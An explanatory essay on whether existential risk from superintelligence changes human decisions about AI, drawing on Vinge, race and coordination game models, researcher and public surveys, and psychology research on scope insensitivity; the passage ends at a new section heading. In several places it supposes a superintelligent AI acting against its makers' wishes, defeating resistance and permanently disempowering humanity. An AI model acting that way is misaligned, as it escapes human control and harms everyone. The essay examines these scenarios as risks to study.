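# Does the existential risk from superintelligence change how humanity decides about AI?

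## The question and the ideas it needs

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. No such system exists yet, and nobody knows whether one is possible. Scientists, company heads and some governments have warned that it could end humanity, most visibly in open letters of 2023 and 2025. Companies whose chiefs had signed such a warning continued to build more capable systems. Whether a danger of that size changes what people decide is a question about human behaviour, so most of the evidence comes from psychology, economics, political science and the history of earlier dangerous technologies.

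### Superintelligence and existential risk

The words "nearly every field" exclude systems like a chess program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. A widely cited definition, as worded by IEEE, the international engineers' association, requires a system to greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, narrow this to domains that matter economically and concede that no definition is generally accepted. The difference matters little for arguments about danger, which need only a system that can out-plan and out-invent the people trying to control it.

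The idea that such a machine might arrive suddenly goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

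Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, acknowledges that many people have since questioned the argument. One doubt is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had written that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Yet the abstract of his 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

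An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish it from catastrophic risk by whether humanity could recover. They describe a catastrophe as affecting about a tenth of the world's population but leaving people who can rebuild, as Europe did after the Black Death killed a third of its inhabitants. An existential disaster leaves either no survivors or survivors who can never rebuild. For AI, they include extinction, advanced systems that permanently disempower humanity, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Societies usually learn safety from their accidents, but they would have no chance to do so after an existential disaster.

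It is not always clear what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys possible definitions, including the loss of humanity's potential and the loss of its expected value. Suppose a worldwide dictatorship has one chance in a thousand of ever falling. Humanity keeps its potential, because a good future remains possible, but loses almost all of the expected value, because that future is so unlikely. The dictatorship is therefore an existential catastrophe only under the second definition, while extinction is one under both.

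### Vinge's claim

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted that fear of such a machine would not stop people from trying to build it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the technical means for superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the world stop working and a new reality takes over. He thought human extinction was one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening. Even if every government understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it, he wrote, "progress toward the goal would continue".

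Vinge's reason was competition. He thought every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures somebody else gets there first. He applied the same reasoning to safety measures, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the more dangerous design. He allowed that the singularity might be technically impossible. He also remarked that humans start the process and so can still influence its initial conditions, though they may not know how best to do so.

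All this was reasoning rather than evidence, so it makes sense to treat Vinge's claim as a hypothesis to test. He predicts that development will continue even when governments understand and fear the danger, so continued development supports his claim only where governments do understand and fear it. If leaders disbelieve the warning, or believe it but judge the benefits worth the risk, development will continue without competition forcing it.

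People disagree about whether the AI record supports Vinge's claim. Some think humanity has recognised a mortal danger and failed to act, much as he foresaw. Others think continued development is a reasonable response to a risk that is doubtful or outweighed by the benefits. If so, governments never had the deadly fear he assumed, and his claim remains untested. Still others think behaviour has begun to change, which would mean the claim is turning out to be false.

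### What would count as a changed decision

Vinge's wording is loose because "continue" covers both fast and very slow development. A more precise test is to look for change in four things: what leaders say, what rules they adopt, what they spend on precaution, and how fast development goes.

Statements about the risk, such as signatures on an open letter, require the least sacrifice, though they may embarrass the signatory later. Rules require more, whether they take the form of a company policy, a law, a treaty or a moratorium, which is an agreed or imposed halt to a line of development. A rule is stronger evidence that the risk changed a decision if someone enforces it and if it forbids something that developers would otherwise have done. Spending on precaution uses money, researchers and computing power that could have gone into a stronger product. A developer that slows down may lose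 its lead.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) define pace precisely in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a model in which two firms each choose a speed of development from zero (a pause) to one (the maximum). A safety threshold *X*, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. The danger depends on *D* = *A* − *X*, where *A* is the leading firm's capability. There is no risk while *D* is zero or less. When *D* is above zero, the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet) is positive and never falls as *D* grows.

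Racing means developing at speed one. Pacing means developing only as fast as safety work advances. A firm that pauses after running ahead remains in danger until safety catches up, which takes *D*/*g*. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, a firm two years of full-speed work ahead of safety would have to pause for four years.

A change at one level may not lead to change at the others. For example, a government can pass a law that doesn't slow AI development. Development can also slow because chips or money run short, which isn't evidence of whether the risk changed anyone's mind. The strongest evidence would be that concern about disaster made development slower than it would otherwise have been.

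Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI firms, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, spoke in favour of pacing, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. Companies also paused some of their own work that year, but as of autumn 2026 no law or treaty limits how fast they may go, and they still compete for the lead.

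### Why a shared danger may not produce restraint

A lower risk of extinction is a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it. Public goods invite free riding, which is enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, concluded that single nations will tend to invest too little in preventing disasters in general. Superintelligence fits this pattern because a loss of control would threaten both the developer and its rival, as Roussel and colleagues point out.

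An example with invented numbers shows the incentives. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or to pace. Without the risk of disaster, each gains 6 if both pace. If both race, competition reduces each developer's gain to 4. If only one races, it gains 8 and the other gets nothing. But each developer that races raises the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, and each developer loses 10 if disaster happens. A lone racer can then expect 8 minus a tenth of 10, which is 7. These are the expected gains, A's first and B's second.

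| Disaster costs 10 | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| A races | 7, −1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 6 by pacing and 7 by racing. If B races, A gets −1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 6 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both cooperated. Mutual racing is also the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone.

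The shortfall is worse when other countries are also at risk. Suppose a hundred countries, including those of A and B, would each lose 10 in a disaster. If B is pacing and A decides to pace as well, the risk falls by ten percentage points, which is worth 1 to each country and 100 in total. But A weighs only its own gain of 1 against the 2 it gives up by not racing.

Now raise the cost of a disaster from 10 to 30 and leave everything else alone.

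| Disaster costs 30 | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| A races | 5, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B paces, A now gets 6 from pacing and only 5 from racing. If B races, A still does better by racing, which brings −2 instead of −3. So there are two equilibria, one in which both pace and one in which both race, and A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. This is a coordination game, a situation with several equilibria in which each party will cooperate if it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues illustrate the logic with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart, so each will go wherever the other is going.

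The worse the disaster would be, the less A needs to trust B for pacing to be A's better choice. If the disaster would mean a loss of 30, A does better to pace if it thinks B is more likely to pace than to race. If the loss would be 22, A must be more than 90 percent sure that B will pace, and if it would be 38, A need only be just over 10 percent sure. Above 40, A does better to pace whatever B does, and below 20, A does better to race whatever B does.

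These calculations use only the cost of extinction multiplied by its probability, so two developers who agree on how bad extinction would be can still face different incentives if they disagree about how likely it is. A developer that thinks each racer adds one percentage point of risk, rather than ten, reaches the coordination game only when the cost exceeds 200.

If existential risk is very low, as sceptics believe, there may be no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated game in which unsafe development beats safe development in every round, whatever the rival does. Without a final risk of disaster, two players who are always unsafe expect to score 68 each over the whole game, against 59 for two who are always safe, so racing is better for both. If unsafe play carries a chance *p* of losing everything, the 68 shrinks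 to (1 − *p*) × 68. Once *p* passes about 13 percent, two players who are always safe do better, even though unsafe development still beats safe development within each round.

More elaborate models have bands like those in the invented example. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the disaster risk is low, both racing and pacing are equilibria when it is moderate, and only pacing is an equilibrium when it is high. Roussel and colleagues, whose paper has not been peer reviewed, find that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest once the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the gain from winning.

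These results challenge Vinge's claim. In game-theoretic terms, he held that no amount of fear gets the players out of the prisoner's dilemma, but in the models enough fear does. His claim can still hold only if real developers never come to expect a large enough loss, or if among many developers there will always be one that does not. His remark that "someone else" will get there first points to the second possibility, which a game with two identical players cannot rule out.

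A single round also gives players no chance to respond to what a rival did last time. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues often cooperated.

### From a warning to a decision

The game assumes that A and B already know how likely disaster is and how much they would mind it. Real leaders start with a warning that they may not believe, and disbelief alone could explain inaction. Those who believe it still have to treat the death of everyone as far worse than a large disaster, although people's concern tends to grow much more slowly than the number of lives at stake. Concern then has to lead to action, which depends partly on whether people think any available action would work. Even someone who is concerned and thinks action would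 work may favour development, because they have to weigh the risk against the great advances in medicine and science that superintelligence could also bring.

After that, the obstacle is cooperation. Grey and Segerie list coordination failures among the factors that make every AI risk worse, because they can block collective action even when everyone agrees on the problem. Laboratory experiments show how groups behave when they face a shared loss, including when nobody knows what threshold triggers it. Rivalry also rewards whoever holds back least. Governments act through politics, where most people can say an issue worries them when a pollster raises it but still rank it low among the problems they think important.

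We can test the whole path at once against two periods of history. The first is the record of decisions about earlier technologies that also threatened catastrophe. The second is the AI incidents of 2026, which put companies and governments closer to the position Vinge imagined, because they could see the danger clearly while their rivals kept working on AI.

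## Who believes the risk, and what follows from disbelief

The simplest explanation for continued AI development is that people do not believe the warnings. It does not require a theory of free riding or racing.

### What AI researchers estimate

Most of the evidence on experts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the October 2023 survey. The group invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and kept the invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views about risk. Of those contacted, 2,778 replied, or 15 percent.

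The question was how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher who got it saw one of three versions, assigned at random.

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

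The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Between 41 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the version, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

The researchers' answers are inconsistent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of those ways combined. Yet researchers who read about losing control gave higher estimates, probably because a named cause makes disaster easier to imagine. Wording can have a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold between two ways of asking. Those who saw the odds of some rare events as examples gave much lower estimates.

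AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the median answer to the main question had doubled to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Only a tenth of those contacted replied. The sample probably also contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on.

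Campaigners tend to simplify the result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence with current methods, described it in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as roughly a 10 percent chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". But the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

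Other groups give very different numbers. Karger and colleagues ran a tournament in 2022 for specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Excluding the few zeros, nine-tenths of the forecasts lay between about one in a million and 37 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5 percent before it began. Most of them presumably came because they already took the danger seriously.

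Experts as a group don't dismiss the risk, but they don't agree that it is 10 percent, and this disagreement matters for the incentives to race. In the repeated race game described earlier, mutual safety scores higher than mutual racing once the chance of losing everything passes about 13 percent. The game's scores are arbitrary, but under them the median researcher would race and the most worried quarter would not.

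People can also sincerely believe in the risk without it being their main concern. Portfolio mentions a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern about AI in their own words, and only 3 percent named existential risk.

### What the public believes

Most Americans took the danger seriously well before the incidents of 2026. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports that in a May 2023 Quinnipiac University poll, 54 percent said AI would threaten humanity and 31 percent said it would help. It also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which about six in ten saw a threat. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

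Three polls from September and October 2026 seem to give very different results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults, described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), found that 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, found that only 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction.

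The polls mostly agree if we count only the strongest answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38 percent were "very" concerned, and in the Politico poll, 37 percent thought destruction almost certain or the risk significant. Both figures are close to the 33 percent who saw a high risk. Somewhat more than a third of Americans are seriously worried, and another quarter to a third will agree with a milder statement. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" may still think extinction very unlikely.

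People also worry about AI risks other than superintelligence. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

There is less evidence from other countries. In a November 2026 poll of 1,800 Russians, 59 percent thought fears that AI would escape human control were justified and 31 percent thought they were exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*.

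Support for restraint also depends on the alternatives a pollster offers. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious path, found that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up (Vox, *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*). The following year it offered a choice between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be first, a wording that favors the careful option. 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach (TIME, *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*).

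Support falls when the question mentions stopping. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favored a pause and 31 percent favored continuing. When Quinnipiac offered several speeds of development, 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that people preferred slowing to stopping.

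Majorities of Americans were worried about AI and wanted to slow it down as early as 2023, so public disbelief can't explain why there was so little restraint. But people can tell a pollster this without giving anything up, and many of them rank AI low among their voting issues. Disbelief among decision-makers might help explain the lack of restraint. President Trump, whose government could impose a limit, has called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH.

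### The case for disbelief

Public worry is not evidence that the danger is real. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 55 percent of AI researchers thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

One reason for doubt is that the argument for extinction has many steps. Superintelligence has to be possible, somebody has to build it, it has to act against its makers' wishes, it has to defeat everyone who resists, and the result has to be permanent. If each step is 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability of all five is about 17 percent. If each is 30 percent likely, the probability is about a quarter of one percent, close to the superforecasters' figure. A story with many vivid steps can seem more likely than it is, because people judge whether the steps fit together and forget to multiply their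 probabilities.

It is also hard to say how the killing would happen. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger, as conceding that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. The article also describes a report from the research organisation RAND, whose researchers concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. In their scenario for an engineered pandemic, humans still carried out the attack.

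People who fear the risk answer that blocking one route is not enough if there are several, and that even 17 percent would be an appalling chance of extinction. They add that a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win without knowing how. But if the lack of a plausible scenario never counts against their claim, it is difficult to see what would.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to using such probabilities at all. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from how often similar houses have burned. For superintelligence, there are no comparable past events and no tested theory from which to calculate the risk. They therefore think governments should not restrict anyone based on these estimates. The inconsistent survey answers support their doubts.

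But a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess that the risk is small. If nobody can defend a figure of 10 percent, the same is true of 0.1 percent. The disagreement is then about whether developers have to justify continuing or their opponents have to justify stopping them.

Predictions about AI have a poor record too. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found them still divided over whether the intelligence explosion he described could happen.

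Recent forecasts, however, have tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress. AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 they gave an even chance of this by 2060. A year later the date was 2047, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042. In 2023 they thought machines were 22 years away from proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, although it warned that some might contain errors. Such fast progress weakens the argument that superintelligence is too distant to worry about, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be hostile or uncontrollable. The failure of every past prediction of human extinction isn't reassuring, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

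Companies may also benefit from seeming dangerous, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on frontier risks, told CityNews that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help AI labs recruit. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks centralised control of AI is the bigger danger, and other sceptics quoted by TVW fear that rules will favour large companies over small competitors. If these sceptics are right, restraint could do harm as well as waste time.

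The commercial motive can't account for all of the concern. Most of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts work outside the AI companies. Companies also have reasons to play down the danger, since it invites regulation, and Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of doing so. A company's motives affect how far we should trust its statements, but they don't determine whether those statements are true.

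Perhaps the most developed alternative is Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to treat AI as a normal technology (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform society because factories, laws and habits had to change first. If AI spreads at a similar speed, people will see failures while they are small and can control systems with familiar methods such as audits and limits on access, so society could learn from its accidents.

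Much depends on whether AI could become dangerous before it is widely adopted. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. A company can use AI in its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's side can answer that research has bottlenecks too, such as experiments and the supply of chips. If these keep progress slow, continued development under ordinary regulation is sensible, not a failure that needs explaining. If they do not, waiting for small accidents before acting may mean acting too late.

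### Developers who accept the risk and continue

Disbelief cannot explain why some people who give high estimates of the risk still work at AI companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 percent, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Executives have also warned about AI while pursuing it. Elon Musk called for a six-month pause in 2023 and warned that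 AI might destroy humanity, then announced his own AI company that July.

Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduces the risk. This is coherent, because if DeepMind will build the same systems without him, his resignation would remove a safety researcher without slowing development. But everyone on a safety team can reason this way, so a company may employ hundreds of frightened people and still develop AI as fast as before. Their work may even help the company keep up that pace, because customers prefer systems that behave reliably.

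Others point to competition and to AI's potential benefits. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, because a rival would continue. One signatory, Jasjeet Sekhon, expects AI to bring enormous benefits, including cures for diseases. Another, Ilya Sutskever, thinks pacing AI development has to be international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

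People with similar fears have drawn the opposite conclusion. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the results. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half. He says companies exaggerate the extent to which this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

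People who warn of the risk but keep working in AI may still believe what they say, because they may think leaving would achieve nothing. Belief has led some of them to work on safety, sign public statements and, in a few cases, leave their jobs. It has not led them to agree that development should stop.

The surveys show the same gap on a larger scale. Between 2023 and 2024 the median researcher's estimate of the risk doubled, but the share who wanted slower progress stayed at about 34 percent. Only the share who wanted "much slower" progress rose, from 5 to 9 percent. Since 51 percent put the risk at 10 percent or more, at least one researcher in six must have given an estimate that high without wanting AI to slow down. Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half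 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but the result is hard to compare with the earlier ones because this survey included an option to stop.

Competition can't explain researchers' reluctance to slow AI down. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues told researchers to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody could lose a lead by slowing down. Only about a third wanted slower progress, and slightly more wanted faster progress. Yet 70 percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more. It seems that many researchers who take the risk seriously want more safety work but don't think it requires slower development.

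## How people weigh the death of everyone

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent may still treat it as one worry among several. Psychologists have proposed reasons why people give such a large danger so little weight. Most of the evidence comes from research on oil spills, epidemics and climate change, and few researchers have tested whether the same effects apply to extinction, let alone to AI.

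### When the numbers get large

People's concern tends to grow far more slowly than the number of lives at stake, a tendency called scope insensitivity. The best-known example involves birds and comes from research that Exxon commissioned after its tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in 1989. Exxon expected officials to calculate the damage partly from surveys of what people would pay to protect nature, so it hired researchers to test whether such surveys are valid.

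*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey of shoppers in two malls. It asked the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, for nets to keep migratory waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people would pay 10 percent more on average to save a hundred times as many birds. The median was $25 in all three groups.

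The economist Richard Carson, who defends these surveys, thinks their design produced much of this result. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) points out that the questionnaires also gave the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of all the birds in the region, so anyone who thought in percentages saw three small numbers. He adds that shoppers filled in the forms quickly and that a few huge answers distorted the averages. Other researchers later gave the same questionnaire to people who thought aloud as they answered. When Carson left out the two largest answers from that study, the averages rose with the number of birds, from $54 to $62 to $88, but a hundredfold increase in birds still raised the average by less than two-thirds.

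Later work suggests that people probably do respond to scale, but weakly. In *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017) found that 49 percent of studies from 1987 to 2001 failed to show that people would pay more for a larger amount of a good, as did 59 percent of later studies. They could measure how steeply payment rose in 21 studies. In 12 of these, the elasticity was below 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in the good would multiply payment by at most 2.5. If concern about human deaths followed that pattern, the death of all eight billion people would trouble us at most about four times as much as a disaster that killed eight million.

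Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, thinks people become numb to large numbers of deaths because feelings move them more than arithmetic does. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked participants how many people a medical institute would have to save from a disease to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Participants seemed to value each life saved less when more people were in danger.

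Not all related findings have held up. In a well-known 2007 experiment, Slovic and two colleagues found that people gave more when told about one named hungry girl than when given statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with a larger sample and found no such difference.

It is also unclear what numbing implies for extinction. If people judge a rescue partly by the share of the endangered group it saves, a disaster that kills 100 percent of humanity should stand out. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by the campaign group PauseAI, nevertheless applies numbing to AI. It argues that a 1 percent chance of eight billion deaths should matter as much as the certain death of 80 million people, and that people fail to feel this. The group offers no data on AI, so its claim about what people feel is an inference from other risks.

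### Whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only extinction would also prevent all the generations that could have followed.

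Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99 percent to 80 percent, which made recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80 percent dead and everyone dead. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The researchers counted people who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

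They put the question to 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Each participant saw one version. The table shows what share of the participants who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | Existential risk as top cause |
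|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Kills people, but any survivors' descendants have a long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people would say, but their answer isn't an arithmetic mistake. At today's population, the step from nobody dead to 80 percent dead kills about 6.4 billion people, and the step from there to extinction kills about 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only people now alive will find the first step worse. The disagreement with Parfit is about whether to count people who would never be born, and philosophers disagree about that too.

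But many participants apparently hadn't thought about the future. The share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled when participants were reminded only that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future, while extinction would leave no future. The zebra and sterility versions suggest that thinking about billions of violent deaths also kept people from thinking about much else. With fewer deaths to picture, more people noticed that a species would end. The evidence from the sterility version is weaker, because the increase in the American sample could have been due to chance.

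Describing a very good future had the largest effect, but the reason is unclear. That version described a world without war, crime or depression. It also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the basic version didn't. Few people expect such a good future. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, the average participant thought the future would be about as good as the present. Participants who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse.

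The main finding is fairly robust, since it appeared in all three samples of people with no special interest in the subject, and Schubert and colleagues report five more studies that support it. But the researchers did not specify what caused the catastrophe, so the finding may differ for one caused by AI.

How much people value future generations explains less about their decisions on AI than it may seem to. Someone who cares only about people now alive should still think extinction 1.25 times as bad as a disaster that kills 80 percent of them, and either would justify great precautions. Future generations matter most when the risk is tiny or the precautions are very expensive. If the chance of extinction is one in a million, the expected loss among the living is about 8,000 lives, and many other programmes could save that many for less money. If trillions of future people count as well,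 the same chance could outweigh nearly everything else.

Nearly nine in ten participants who had made existential risk their main cause found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may lead people to take up the cause. Participants may also have formed the judgement after taking up the cause, because the researchers recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and groups devoted to existential risk, where Parfit's argument is familiar.

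### An important problem, but seldom the most important

People who think extinction would be terrible may still want governments to deal with something else first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of Americans and Chinese people. In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

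Low estimates of the risk do not explain why people put other problems first. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 percent. The median American said the chance would have to be 30 percent before preventing extinction became the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 percent. An American who adopted the median AI researcher's estimate of 10 percent would still put other problems first.

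A threshold of 30 percent looks like scope insensitivity, which Coleman and colleagues tested for with 1,000 Americans. Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. Then all the participants answered the same question about a risk that would kill all of humanity. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. The comparison seems to have helped people see how much larger the loss would be.

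Their priorities did not change, though. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring issues such as healthcare and education) to +3 (strongly favouring preventing extinction), the group that had considered the city averaged 0.64 and the other group 0.54, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In another experiment with 568 people, some spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would cause. Most of them could do this correctly in practice problems. The training did not change their thresholds or priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12 to 5 percent, so more of them thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority.

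These results suggest that people don't set their priorities by comparing the probability of extinction with a threshold. They may produce such numbers only because a researcher asks for them. If so, convincing people that the risk is 20 percent rather than 5 percent could change what they tell a pollster without changing what they want the government to do.

The ranking need not be a mistake either. The best use of the next dollar depends on what it would achieve as well as what is at stake, and a clinic has more predictable results than a programme against extinction. In the American survey, 92 percent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues did not ask how much people thought humanity could achieve. Some participants may also feel a stronger duty to people who are suffering now. Advanced AI was only one of several example causes of extinction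 in the studies, so a survey about AI alone might find a different order.

### Learning about a danger that can happen only once

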